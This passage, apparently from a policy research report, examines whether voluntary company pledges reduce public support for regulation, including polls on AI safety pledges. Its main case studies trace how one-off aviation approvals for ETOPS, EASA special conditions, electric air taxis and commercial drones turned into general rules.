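
Credibility probably explains some of the gap between the Swiss results and the American ones. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that companies had agreed to act, and some scenarios also gave the result, for example that wind farms had cut bird deaths by 60%. Kolcava's respondents read the companies' own promises. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) examined credibility more directly, using a Swiss referendum on how companies behave in other countries. About 60% of its 1,564 respondents initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives lowered that support, but only credible ones lowered it substantially.

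Kolcava, like Dana and Nadler, found that responses also depend on people's political views, so a study's average depends partly on whom it surveys. Two of the American samples were environmental activists, and activists resemble the Swiss respondents who supported law less after reading about voluntary efforts.

Asking each person twice is a less likely explanation. It could exaggerate an effect by making the change in scenario obvious, but in the 2018 retest Malhotra and colleagues also compared people who had answered only once and found about the same effects.

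### From survey answers to laws

These surveys all measured opinions soon after people read a short text, but a real pledge competes with other news for attention over months or years. Most also concern the environment. People can see plastic packaging in a shop and buy less of it, but they can do very little about the risks of a new aircraft or an AI model.

It is also unclear how far support would have to fall to stop a law. In the 2018 retest, average support for banning neonics, a group of insecticides that may harm bees, was 59 out of 100 among people who had not read about a voluntary programme. A fall of more than 9 points would have put the average below the midpoint. Among the officials surveyed in 2016, the share who supported the law at all fell by 11 percentage points when every firm joined. Changes of this size could matter in a close vote, but a law can also fail because of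 lobbying or a crowded legislative calendar, and pledges might affect those in ways that surveys would not detect.

Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, Heeb, Kölbel, Ramelli and Vasileva (2023) offered people in a sample of 2,051 the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund. The offer did not reduce their support for the law, and voting and investment patterns across Switzerland were consistent with this result. But the participants chose for themselves whether to invest, so the study provides little evidence about how people react when companies act for them.

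### Public opinion on AI pledges

No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have tested whether safety pledges by AI companies change support for AI law. Polls show what people think of self-regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

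People care less about who makes the rules when they have to weigh it against other features of a proposal. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. Each proposal combined an objective (safety or innovation), an authority (government or companies) and a level (national or international). Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government to company self-regulation by only about 3. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Proposals that left companies in charge still scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so many people might accept self-regulation if they thought it put safety first.

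Opinion on AI also shifts when a milder option is available. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% if the alternative came with mandatory guardrails. Malhotra and colleagues found a similar fall in support for bans, but the milder option in this poll was binding. The poll did not offer a voluntary one, so it cannot show whether a pledge would have had the same effect.

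The earlier experiments have mixed implications for AI. Nearly all the leading developers have signed safety pledges, which should make forestalling legislation easier, but the pledges may not be credible enough. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% of 1,690 US adults thought that the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public. Neither survey can show how the pledges affected opinion, because neither compared people who knew about them with people who did not. Critics could also accuse the companies of something like greenwashing, since Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found gaps in what companies disclose about keeping their promises.

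If pledges weaken demand for law by making people trust companies more, then people who trust companies more should want less regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the effect of trust in industry depended on whether the analysis also included perceived risk. These findings are weak evidence against the idea that pledges reduce demand for law, because someone can distrust an industry and still think that a particular promise makes a strict law unnecessary.

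Repeated surveys would help only if they could separate the effect of pledges from that of other events between surveys. For example, a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in mid-2025 found 74% support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024, but pledges are only one of many possible reasons for the drop.

A proper test of whether voluntary pledges weaken demand for law would be inexpensive. Researchers could tell one random group that all the major developers publish safety frameworks, tell a second that half of them do, and tell a third nothing. They would then ask everyone how much they support two laws, one making the published frameworks compulsory and a much stricter one, such as a licence for training the most capable models. A fourth group could also read about a company that broke its promise.

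## Aviation: rulemaking records that trace rules back to single approvals

Researchers can use official records to trace where a rule's terms came from. Surveys can't show this, though they can measure whether people still want a law after firms act. US agencies normally publish their reasons with a draft rule and their answers to commenters with the final text, and the European aviation authority does much the same. The documents usually describe how officials dealt with the problem before, so a reader can check which earlier approvals the documents cite, compare the terms, and see who objected.

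Aviation is well suited to tracing rules back to single approvals because authorities certify every design individually. But agencies write the rulemaking records themselves, and they have a reason to present a new rule as the natural continuation of something that worked. Starting from finished rules also misses the approvals that never led to one. Proposals that an authority cut back or withdrew fill part of that gap.

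### How the FAA writes a special condition

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) begins a certification project by settling the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these requirements come from general rules, such as Part 25 of the aviation regulations, which covers large airliners.

When those rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA adds special conditions. Under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, these must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the general rules. The FAA's *What is a special condition?* (2012) classes a special condition as a regulation, so it binds the applicant just as Part 25 does.

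US law does not require public comment on a rule for one applicant, but the FAA publishes proposed special conditions for comment anyway. Under *14 C.F.R. § 11.38*, the FAA can skip advance notice if waiting would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on a nearly identical condition. In those cases, it invites comments when it publishes the final version. So the more often the FAA repeats a condition, the less chance a later applicant has to contest it before it applies.

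The special condition then becomes part of the certification basis. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* explains that the special conditions for the Javelin, a small jet, would also apply to any later model with the same feature on the same certificate. A different company's aircraft needs its own special condition, although the FAA can reuse the text.

The agency still works this way. In June 2026 it published a special condition for a Honeywell modification that opens previously isolated electronics on the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks, according to a monthly list from the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA, 2026). A month later ARSA listed another special condition, on side-facing seats in a Boeing 747-8.

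### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

US airline rules long kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine, unless the FAA authorised a longer flying time. The limit reflected how reliable engines were when regulators wrote it. Aircraft with three or four engines had no such limit, because they could lose one and still have at least two.

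*Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the FAA rule that replaced the individual permissions, recounts their history. The agency made the first exceptions in 1977, when it allowed flights up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean. Airlines then wanted to fly twin-engine airplanes from the United States to Europe. In June 1985 the FAA published an advisory circular, a guidance document that is not binding in itself, on how to get permission to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the maximum to 180 minutes in a second circular in December 1988. Such flights became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

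The FAA gave permission in two parts. The manufacturer had to show that the combination of aircraft and engine was suitable, and the airline had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft. The FAA judged reliability mainly by the rate at which engines shut down in flight. The table gives the requirements under the 1988 circular and later policy.

| Maximum time from an airport | First available | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
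|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977 | – | None |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | – | Current 180-minute approval |

A rate of 0.05 means one shutdown in 20,000 engine-hours, and 0.02 means one in 50,000. An aircraft with a rate between the two could start at 120 minutes if its maker identified fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. An application for 180 minutes could follow after a year in service.

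Before any of this, the aircraft normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of ordinary service. Airlines therefore collected most of the early evidence on routes close to airports, where an engine failure was less dangerous. Investigators looked for the cause of each engine shutdown and turned the findings into a list of required fixes.

The FAA later created a second route to approval for the Boeing 777, a new aircraft with no service record. Boeing had to show that the 777 did not have the design flaws of earlier aircraft, and the plane had to pass more demanding ground and flight tests. A special system for reporting and fixing problems stayed in place during early service.

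Worldwide ETOPS traffic grew from fewer than 1,000 flights a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before the programme, the FAA considered 0.02 the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve. The rate then fell to 0.01 or lower, which the agency credits to design improvements and aggressive maintenance under ETOPS. This is plausible because makers had to keep finding and fixing the causes of shutdowns to stay within the limit. But engines had been improving for years before ETOPS, which is why airlines asked for longer routes. Shutdown rates also improved on aircraft with more than two engines, to which ETOPS did not apply. The FAA treats this as a benefit that spread from twin-engine aircraft, but all engines may have been improving anyway.

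Manufacturers paid for the design changes, and airlines paid for extra checks before departure, engine monitoring and staff training. The limit on the shutdown rate was also harder on small airlines. Under the later limit of 0.01, a fleet of 100 twins, each flying ten hours a day, could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit. A fleet of ten would exceed it after one shutdown and, because the FAA averages over 12 months, would stay above it for a year. Airlines worried that regulators would then withdraw their permission, but the FAA promised not to do so because of a high rate alone.

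### The 2007 rule

In the 1990s the FAA decided it could no longer run such a large programme as a set of special permissions. In June 2000 it asked an advisory committee to write a general rule. The working group had more than 50 members from airlines, manufacturers, pilot unions, regulators and groups representing accident victims' families. The FAA published the group's draft almost unchanged in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003). In the final rule of January 2007, the FAA described the requirements as "based almost exclusively" on its existing ETOPS programme.

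The rule also applied to firms that had never asked for ETOPS permission. It covered passenger aircraft with three or four engines, and charter aircraft, when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport. Their operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of safe flying showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that engines were only part of the problem. A fire, a sick passenger or a loss of cabin pressure can force any aircraft to divert, and airlines were flying over more remote regions while some of the airports they relied on were closing.

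Some of its evidence came from Boeing. In a sample of 73 losses of cabin pressure on Boeing aircraft between 1980 and 2000, 33 were on aircraft with more than two engines. Boeing also calculated that a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight would not have enough fuel to reach either its origin or its destination if it lost pressure between about 7 and 12½ hours after take-off. These are reasonable arguments, but Boeing had a commercial interest, since its twin-engine 777 competed with the four-engine Airbus A340.

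The objectors won several concessions. The FAA dropped the special maintenance programme for aircraft with more than two engines, exempted all-cargo flights on those aircraft from most of the rule, and gave manufacturers eight years before new aircraft had to meet the design standards. It later delayed some compliance dates again. The agency estimated the rule's total cost at $20.9 million over 16 years, including $7.7 million for airlines and US manufacturers of aircraft with more than two engines.

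Holders of earlier approvals received more favorable treatment. Twin-engine airplanes that already had ETOPS approval could continue without recertification. For approvals up to 180 minutes, existing twin-engine types were also exempt from three new design requirements, including a low-fuel alert. The FAA had justified that alert by citing two incidents, in 1983 and 2001, in which twin-engine airplanes ran out of fuel and landed without power.

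### Europe's recurring special conditions

The European authority, EASA, also writes special conditions and keeps generic versions of those it uses repeatedly. In May 2011 it proposed moving a group of them, with related guidance, into CS-25, its code for large aeroplanes. CS-25 is formally non-binding, but EASA uses it to set the certification basis for new designs. A special condition that enters the code therefore affects manufacturers that had no part in the original approvals.

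EASA received 82 comments and answered them in its *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2011-09* (2012). The final proposal covered 14 subjects, including side-stick controls, steep landing approaches and software that stops pilots from exceeding an aircraft's limits.

Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, thought the terms for steep approaches too lenient. It wanted a lower height for starting the final levelling-off before touchdown, and an extra test on a path one degree steeper than planned. EASA refused, saying it was offering "the standards applied to recent EASA certifications". When EASA later proposed rules on landing in abnormal configurations, Airbus asked it to leave the subject to an FAA working group. EASA replied that the topic was mature enough because it had consistently applied a generic version of the rules. Both answers rely on precedent,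 which shows that manufacturers can meet a requirement but doesn't address Transport Canada's concern about risk.

Boeing had more success with the terms for tow vehicles that lift an aircraft's nose wheel. EASA's proposal followed a 2001 European policy. Boeing argued that it would make aircraft manufacturers approve each vehicle, whereas Boeing had published criteria for 15 years and let vehicle makers self-certify. EASA rewrote the guidance to accept both approaches, but left some responsibility with the aircraft manufacturer. Without Boeing's comment, the European approach might have displaced Boeing's accepted practice.

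EASA also withdrew an item on lithium-ion batteries because the subject was still developing. It announced this in November 2012, less than two months before a battery caught fire on a parked Boeing 787. EASA kept deciding case by case because it had too little experience to write a general rule, which the US Supreme Court accepted in *Chenery* as one reason for an agency to decide that way. At least some of the other items entered the code, since EASA later proposed corrections to the code's text on side sticks and electronic flight controls.

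On 26 June 2026, the FAA similarly proposed to codify "frequently issued exemptions and special conditions" for large aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). Many of the changes concern cabins. They include new categories for aircraft that carry few people or do not fly commercially, whose interiors the FAA has often handled case by case (NATA, 2026, *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards*). The FAA calls the proposal "deregulatory and relieving" because applicants would need fewer individual decisions. It expects the changes to lower costs for itself and industry. Comments were due on 25 August, but the FAA extended the deadline.

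### Electric air taxis

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, applied in November 2018 to certify an electric aircraft that carries a pilot and four passengers. It has six tilting propellers, so it takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The Air Current reported that the FAA first planned to treat such aircraft as small aeroplanes with special conditions. In April 2022 the FAA decided instead to certify them as "powered-lift", a class for which it had no design rules. Special conditions only fill gaps in existing rules, so the agency had to assemble complete criteria for each aircraft.

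The FAA published Joby's airworthiness criteria in March 2024, more than five years after the company applied (*Airworthiness Criteria*, 2024). It took some from the rules for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers and wrote others from scratch. The 46 commenters included rivals such as Archer, Beta, Lilium and Volocopter. Zoox's rivals have little reason to object to NHTSA's conditions for Zoox, but Joby's could expect the FAA to use Joby's criteria as a model when it set theirs.

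The comments changed the result. For example, the FAA had used the term "loss of thrust", which implies that an engine simply fails. On an aircraft with several propellers under computer control, an engine can also produce too much thrust, or a propeller can stick at the wrong angle, so the agency added a requirement to consider any "critical change of thrust". Airbus, EASA, a pilots' union and others asked for a higher safety target, and the FAA responded with two levels of approval. An aircraft with "essential performance" must be able to make a controlled landing after a serious failure, while one with "increased performance" must be able to continue to its destination or an alternate landing site.

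The FAA published separate criteria for Archer's Midnight in May 2024. In November it adopted *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024), a binding rule on pilots and operations. Parts of the rule are permanent, and the rest is a special regulation that lasts ten years. The rule contains no general design standard.

The FAA chose guidance for aircraft design. In July 2025 it issued *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, an advisory circular with ready-made criteria drawn from its experience with recent applications. The criteria cover battery-powered aircraft that weigh up to 12,500 pounds and seat up to six passengers. If they suit a design without changes, the FAA no longer has to publish separate criteria for comment. Applicants can also propose criteria from another company's approved design, but the FAA will check whether they are still up to date. The circular is not binding, and applicants may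 propose other criteria.

The FAA had not certified any electric air taxi by 1 December 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Joby expected FAA pilots to start training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027, before the flight tests that count towards certification, which typically take six to 18 months. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reported that Archer's pilots had not yet switched in flight from hovering to flying on the wings, which Joby's pilots did in April 2025.

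The FAA turned its criteria for individual powered-lift aircraft into general guidance before any aircraft had passed them. With ETOPS, by contrast, it had eight years of permissions in the Caribbean before the first circular, and another 22 years of engine data before the rule. The powered-lift criteria reflect engineering analysis and competitors' comments, and nobody yet knows whether they will prevent failures in service. Keeping them in guidance rather than a rule makes them easier to correct.

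### Machine-learning components

Engineers normally show that flight software is safe by tracing each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers can't trace its requirements this way.

EASA started with general guidance. In 2021 it published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist a human, and in 2024 it extended this to systems that work with a human as a team. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to fit the EU's AI Act. The W-shaped development process in EASA's guidance had appeared in a 2020 report on assuring the design of neural networks, which EASA published jointly with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. A company can therefore help shape a general standard through joint research before it holds any approval.

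The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also contains general principles, such as starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishing systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. But it sets no requirements that an applicant can certify against. When there is no accepted way to show compliance, the FAA usually settles the method for a single project in a document called an issue paper. 3D-printed parts are also hard to assess with older methods. Under the FAA's *Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), applicants using them must supply the information set out in a guidance memorandum, and the FAA may then require an issue paper.

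At the end of 2025, neither authority had a binding design standard specific to machine learning. Europe was moving from general guidance towards individual approvals, while US applicants still had to work out much of the detail for each project.

### Applying the five questions

The table answers the first four of the five questions for tracing a rule to an approval.

| Question | ETOPS rule | EASA's changes to CS-25 | Powered-lift circular |
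|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come later? | Yes, 30 years after the first permissions | Yes | Yes, 16 months after Joby's final criteria |
| Do the terms match? | Closely for twins up to 180 minutes, with some additions | Yes, apart from changes after comments | Yes, including the two performance levels |
| Does the record cite the approvals? | Yes, in detail | Yes, as generic items | Yes, as "recent" applications |
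| Does it bind other firms? | Yes, including firms that had opposed it | In practice, through the certification basis | No |

The fifth question is whether the rule would have looked the same without the approvals. Some ETOPS rule was likely anyway, because the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, required its members to set diversion limits for all twin-engine aircraft. The details are harder to explain without the approvals. The 180-minute threshold for four-engine aircraft was the normal ceiling of the programme for twins, and a regulator starting from scratch might well have picked another number. That makes ETOPS the best-documented case of hardening in aviation.

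The CS-25 case is also strong, because EASA said it aimed to reflect its existing certification practice. The link is weaker for powered-lift. Joby's criteria and the later circular both use two performance levels, but EASA already had similar "basic" and "enhanced" categories in its own special condition for vertical take-off aircraft, and several commenters urged the FAA to adopt the European version. Joby's application prompted the FAA to write these terms, but another company's application would probably have led to similar ones.

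### Who gained

Airlines with twin-engine aircraft gained the most from ETOPS, because they could fly long routes on them and save fuel. Later airlines also had an easier start. The FAA could shorten the required 12 months of experience or accept other evidence instead. Manufacturers shared fixes with all operators of the same aircraft, so an airline that bought a proven twin benefited from what was learned from failures on other airlines' flights. A new manufacturer would have faced a harder start, because the FAA's quick route for the 777 required detailed knowledge of what had gone wrong on earlier aircraft, and Boeing had decades of it. The records do not show how many potential competitors this discouraged, if any.

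The powered-lift circular should help later entrants. Joby, Archer and Beta all welcomed it, according to AIN's *FAA Clears eVTOL Certification Path with Rules for Powered-lift Aircraft* (2025), and Warwick, in *FAA Streamlines eVTOL Certification With New Advisory Circular*, expected new applicants to reach agreement with the FAA more easily. Joby said the circular matched its own approach, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Certification Blueprint To AAM Manufacturers*. This is unsurprising, since the FAA based the circular partly on Joby's project.

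The circular sets out the safety goals, but each applicant must still propose its own means of compliance, the detailed design standards and tests that show it has met them. Joby is settling its means of compliance with the FAA through issue papers, which the agency does not generally publish, so a rival can reuse Joby's criteria without learning how Joby satisfied them. A maker whose aircraft runs on hydrogen or seats seven passengers gets even less help, because its aircraft falls outside the limits the FAA set to fit the first applicants' designs.

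Makers of small personal aircraft do not need to follow Joby's path. In July 2026 the FAA accepted an industry standard for light powered-lift aircraft under a separate rule for light-sport aircraft, according to Aero Corner's *The FAA’s MOSAIC Rules Take Effect*.

No company has finished certification, so nobody can yet compare Joby's wait with a later entrant's. A bill introduced in Congress would make such comparisons easier by requiring the FAA to publish a certification plan and expected time ranges for these aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*).

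## Drones: from individual exemptions to general rules

Small commercial drones in the United States went from individual approvals to a general rule in under two years. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014, and its general rule, Part 107, took effect in August 2016. The same step took about 22 years for twin-engine airliners flying over oceans, from the first ETOPS approvals in 1985 to the general rule of 2007. After Part 107, the FAA repeated the sequence for drone flights at night and over people, and it is partway through the sequence for flights beyond the operator's sight.

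### Exemptions under Section 333

In US law a drone is an aircraft. Before Part 107, a company using one for business needed an airworthiness certificate for the drone and a pilot's licence for the person flying it. A 1968 rule also requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. No drone could comply, because the rule was written for pilots on board who look out of the window, according to the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which contains Part 107 and the reasons for it.

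Congress offered a partial way round this in 2012. Section 333 of that year's FAA Modernization and Reform Act told the Transportation Secretary to decide which drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate. The Secretary had to consider their size, weight and speed, how close they would fly to airports and towns, and whether they would stay within the operator's sight.

The FAA used this power to grant exemptions one operator at a time. The first six went to film and video companies, starting with Astraeus Aerial. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 entries, and many holders were small. One page includes real estate photographers, land surveyors, a power utility and the Nez Perce Tribe, which wanted drones for wildlife and forestry research.

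The FAA meant the exemptions to be temporary. On a 2014 web page, it called them an "interim policy that bridges the gap" until it finished the small-drone rule, which it expected to propose later that year. It said the exemptions would also discourage illegal flights by giving firms willing to fly legally a "competitive advantage".

### From the exemptions to Part 107

The FAA proposed Part 107 in February 2015, when it had granted only a few dozen exemptions, and published the final rule in June 2016. The table compares the final rule with the standard conditions in exemptions from 2015 on.

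| Condition | Typical exemption | Part 107 (2016) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | Required | Required | Kept |
| Daylight | No night flight | No night flight, and lights required at twilight | Kept |
| Height | 400 feet | 400 feet, or within 400 feet of a taller structure | Kept, looser near structures |
| Distance from people | 500 feet from anyone not involved, unless sheltered | No flight directly over them | Loosened |
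| Pilot's licence | Licence for crewed aircraft | New drone certificate after a written test | Loosened |
| Observer | Required | Optional | Dropped |
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds | Kept |

Most of the conditions that carried over into the general rules are older than the exemptions. Congress had already defined a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds and listed line of sight among the factors for the FAA to consider. The FAA had recommended a 400-foot ceiling for model aircraft since 1981. The ceiling is the condition the exemptions are most likely to have influenced, because the FAA proposed 500 feet in 2015 and then lowered it to the 400 feet used in the exemptions. But it could have taken that figure from the model-aircraft guidance.

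Most of the conditions that changed were ones the exemptions had added. The clearest example is the pilot's licence. Section 333 let the FAA waive airworthiness certificates but not pilot certificates, so exemption holders needed a licence designed for crewed aircraft, which required at least 20 hours of flying for the lowest grade and 40 for a private licence. The FAA later concluded that this training was a burden with little safety benefit, since it did not cover the problems specific to drones. Under Part 107, anyone aged 16 or over can qualify by passing a written test and a security check, for about $150.

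US drone regulation is the usual example of exemptions turning into a rule, but the United States would probably have had a similar rule without the first round of exemptions, granted under Section 333. Although the rule came later and resembles the exemptions, the FAA was already writing it when it granted the first one, and both drew on the same statute and older guidance.

The FAA gave the exemptions some credit, saying it had developed the rule from public comments and its "experience with the certification, exemption, and COA process" (a COA is a separate permission to use airspace). It gave no count of flights or accidents with this statement, whereas for ETOPS it had published engine shutdown rates.

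Ski resorts and power companies asked the FAA for more freedom because they fly drones in remote places or over their own land. The FAA replied that it did not have enough data to know which precautions were usual in any industry, or even whether all ski areas were remote. By then it had reviewed thousands of petitions, each describing the applicant's business, so the reply suggests that it had learned little about particular uses.

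Some commenters also suggested a step between individual exemptions and a rule. Modovolate Aviation wanted exemptions for whole classes of drones, and the drone maker DJI wanted inspectors to grant routine permission to anyone who met certain standards. The FAA answered that the law required it to publish a proposal and take comments before it could allow new categories. It could therefore grant thousands of individual exemptions on the same terms, but it needed a rulemaking to offer those terms to everyone.

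### What exemption holders kept

The Consumer Electronics Association asked the FAA either to grandfather existing exemptions or to give holders three years to adjust, because of the work and expense each exemption had required. Because the FAA had already found these operations safe, it let holders fly under their exemptions until they expired, normally after two years, or switch to Part 107 at once. It refused the three-year period and said that at renewal it would consider whether a holder still needed an exemption. Part 107 did not cover drones over 55 pounds, so their operators could not switch.

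This protected holders from disruption but gave them almost no advantage over newcomers. Few had reason to stay under the old terms, since the new ones were usually looser. Holders of a crewed-aircraft licence could get a temporary drone certificate as soon as they applied, while other applicants might wait about ten working days for a security check. Apart from this shorter wait, the competitive advantage the FAA had promised lasted less than two years.

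Public agencies and some universities also had a head start, because they could fly drones under a separate law. The Wisconsin Society of Land Surveyors complained that they were using this to win clients before private firms could compete. The FAA replied that it had no power to change who qualified and that the law bars public aircraft from commercial work.

### Flights at night and over people

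Part 107 included its own system of one-off approvals. An operator can ask for a waiver from most of the rule's limits by showing that the flight can be safe on stated terms. The company NetMoby warned that requests would overwhelm the FAA unless it set specific standards for waivers at the start. The agency declined, because fixed standards might exclude safety measures that nobody had invented yet.

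Most early waivers were for night flight. In 2021 the FAA amended Part 107 to allow night flights and some flights over people without a waiver, as the law firm Knobbe Martens describes in *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The provisions for night flight and for flight over people had different origins.

The night-flying part of the 2021 rule followed the waivers closely. A standard night waiver required a light visible for three miles, an observer, and training in the visual illusions that darkness causes. The rule kept the light and added night flying to the pilot's test and training, but dropped the observer. The light is weak evidence that waiver conditions became general rules, since Part 107 had required the same light at twilight from the start. The training is better evidence, because the FAA worked out that specific condition in the waivers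 and then imposed it on every pilot who flies at night.

The FAA had granted few waivers for flights over people and relied on other work to write its rule for them. In February 2016 it convened a committee of industry and other outside members, which in April recommended four categories of drone based on the risk of injury. Part 107 took effect four months later, so the committee's categories cannot have come from waivers. The 2021 rule also has four categories, the first of which is for drones of up to 0.55 pounds. The second and third limit the energy a drone may transfer to a person in a crash to 11 and 25 foot-pounds respectively, and the fourth requires an airworthiness certificate.

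The FAA also relied on the safety record of night flights under waiver, which had produced no reported accidents. How reassuring that record is depends on the number of flights. If n flights produce no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about one accident in 333 flights after 1,000 flights, and one in 33,000 after 100,000. Counting waivers does not give n, because one holder may fly every night and another never. Part 107 also requires a report only after a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or at least $500 of damage, so a near miss with a helicopter would not appear in the accident record.

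### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 lets a drone carry goods for payment only within the operator's sight, and delivery companies could not get past this limit with a waiver alone. They had to become air carriers under Part 135, a set of rules written for small charter and commuter airlines. Alphabet's Wing obtained a Part 135 certificate in April 2019, followed by UPS in September 2019 and Amazon in August 2020. The FAA's *Notice of Availability, Notice of Public Comment Period, and Request for Comment* (2025), on the environmental effects of drone delivery, still treats Part 135 as the route for such flights.

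Each also needed exemptions from rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry a flight manual on board. In 2023 and 2024 the FAA let all three fly without observers posted along the route. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Bridging the Gap* (2023) found that drone companies usually could not comply with the aviation rules as written and had to seek relief, so oversight was largely "by-exception".

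Approved waivers from Part 107 also rose 256%, from about 227 in 2023 to 809 in 2024, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. The article, which uses figures from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, treats the rise as proof of a bottleneck. But approvals could also have risen because the FAA became faster or more lenient. To show a bottleneck, AUVSI would need figures on waiting times and refusals.

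Congress has also made one-off approvals easier to obtain. Under the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, the FAA can allow drone flights by waiving aviation rules, without writing a regulation or requiring the operator to apply for an exemption.

### What the FAA learned from test sites and trials

Drone regulation is a good test of whether one-off approvals produce safety knowledge, because the FAA set out to collect that knowledge. In 2016 it said it would track which limits operators most often asked it to waive, which technology they used and which practices worked best. It planned to compare the conditions it had imposed with accident reports and inspectors' observations, and to use the results in later rules. It had also chosen six test sites, all open by December 2015, where companies and researchers could try out drones and gather data.

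The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2014 that some test site operators were unsure what research the FAA wanted. By January 2020, when GAO published *FAA Could Better Leverage Test Site Program to Advance Drone Integration*, there were seven sites, which had hosted more than 15,000 research flights. The FAA was collecting data from every site but had no plan for analysing the data. It also published little about the results, partly because it worried about revealing companies' proprietary information. GAO recommended that the agency write an analysis plan and tell the public more about how the sites informed its decisions.

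The test sites therefore produced data but little safety knowledge, because the FAA had not worked out what the data showed and firms that had not taken part could see little of it. Secrecy is hard to avoid when companies test their own products, but the FAA could have published results, such as how often drones lost contact with their operators, without naming the companies.

The FAA also ran a series of trials with selected partners:

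- **Pathfinder (2015):** The FAA worked with companies that had approached it, first on flights over cities and flights beyond sight in rural areas, and later on detecting drones near airports. Its partners CNN, PrecisionHawk and BNSF Railway received some of the first Part 107 waivers.
- **Integration Pilot Program (2017–2020):** State, local and tribal governments tested drones with companies, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Wing and UPS obtained their air carrier certificates while taking part.
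- **BEYOND (2020–2025):** Most participants in the previous trial continued, with more emphasis on flights beyond sight. The trial ended with further challenges still to solve, according to Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*.
- **BEYOND Phase 2 (2026):** The FAA announced it on 27 August with room for up to eight new participants, as AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reported.

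The trials clearly helped the firms that took part, several of which gained approvals that others lacked. The trials' effect on general rules is less clear. Eleven years after Pathfinder began, the United States still had no general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA may have needed each trial to find out what to test next, but repeated trials also let it put off a decision.

A later GAO report, *Transforming Aviation* (2026), examines how drones flying beyond their operator's sight avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights. GAO examined the applications and found that most relied on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position. The drone operator picks up the signal and steers clear. The FAA had also approved cameras, microphones and ground radar, each for at least one operator.

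That gives regulators plenty of experience with avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position, but much less with aircraft that do not. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without ADS-B, often at the same low heights as drones. Representatives of private pilots told GAO that the safest arrangement for now would combine ADS-B with a second technology. But GAO's evidence on how well the technologies work came mainly from interviews with about two dozen organisations, and GAO warned that their views might not be typical.

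### The Part 108 proposal

The FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), on 7 August 2025. It would cover delivery, farming, surveying and other uses. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. Manufacturers would instead test them against standards agreed by industry bodies. Operators would need either a permit, for lower-risk work, or a certificate. The official docket lists 1,025,014 comments, compared with about 4,600 on the Part 107 proposal, though mass campaigns probably account for most of them.

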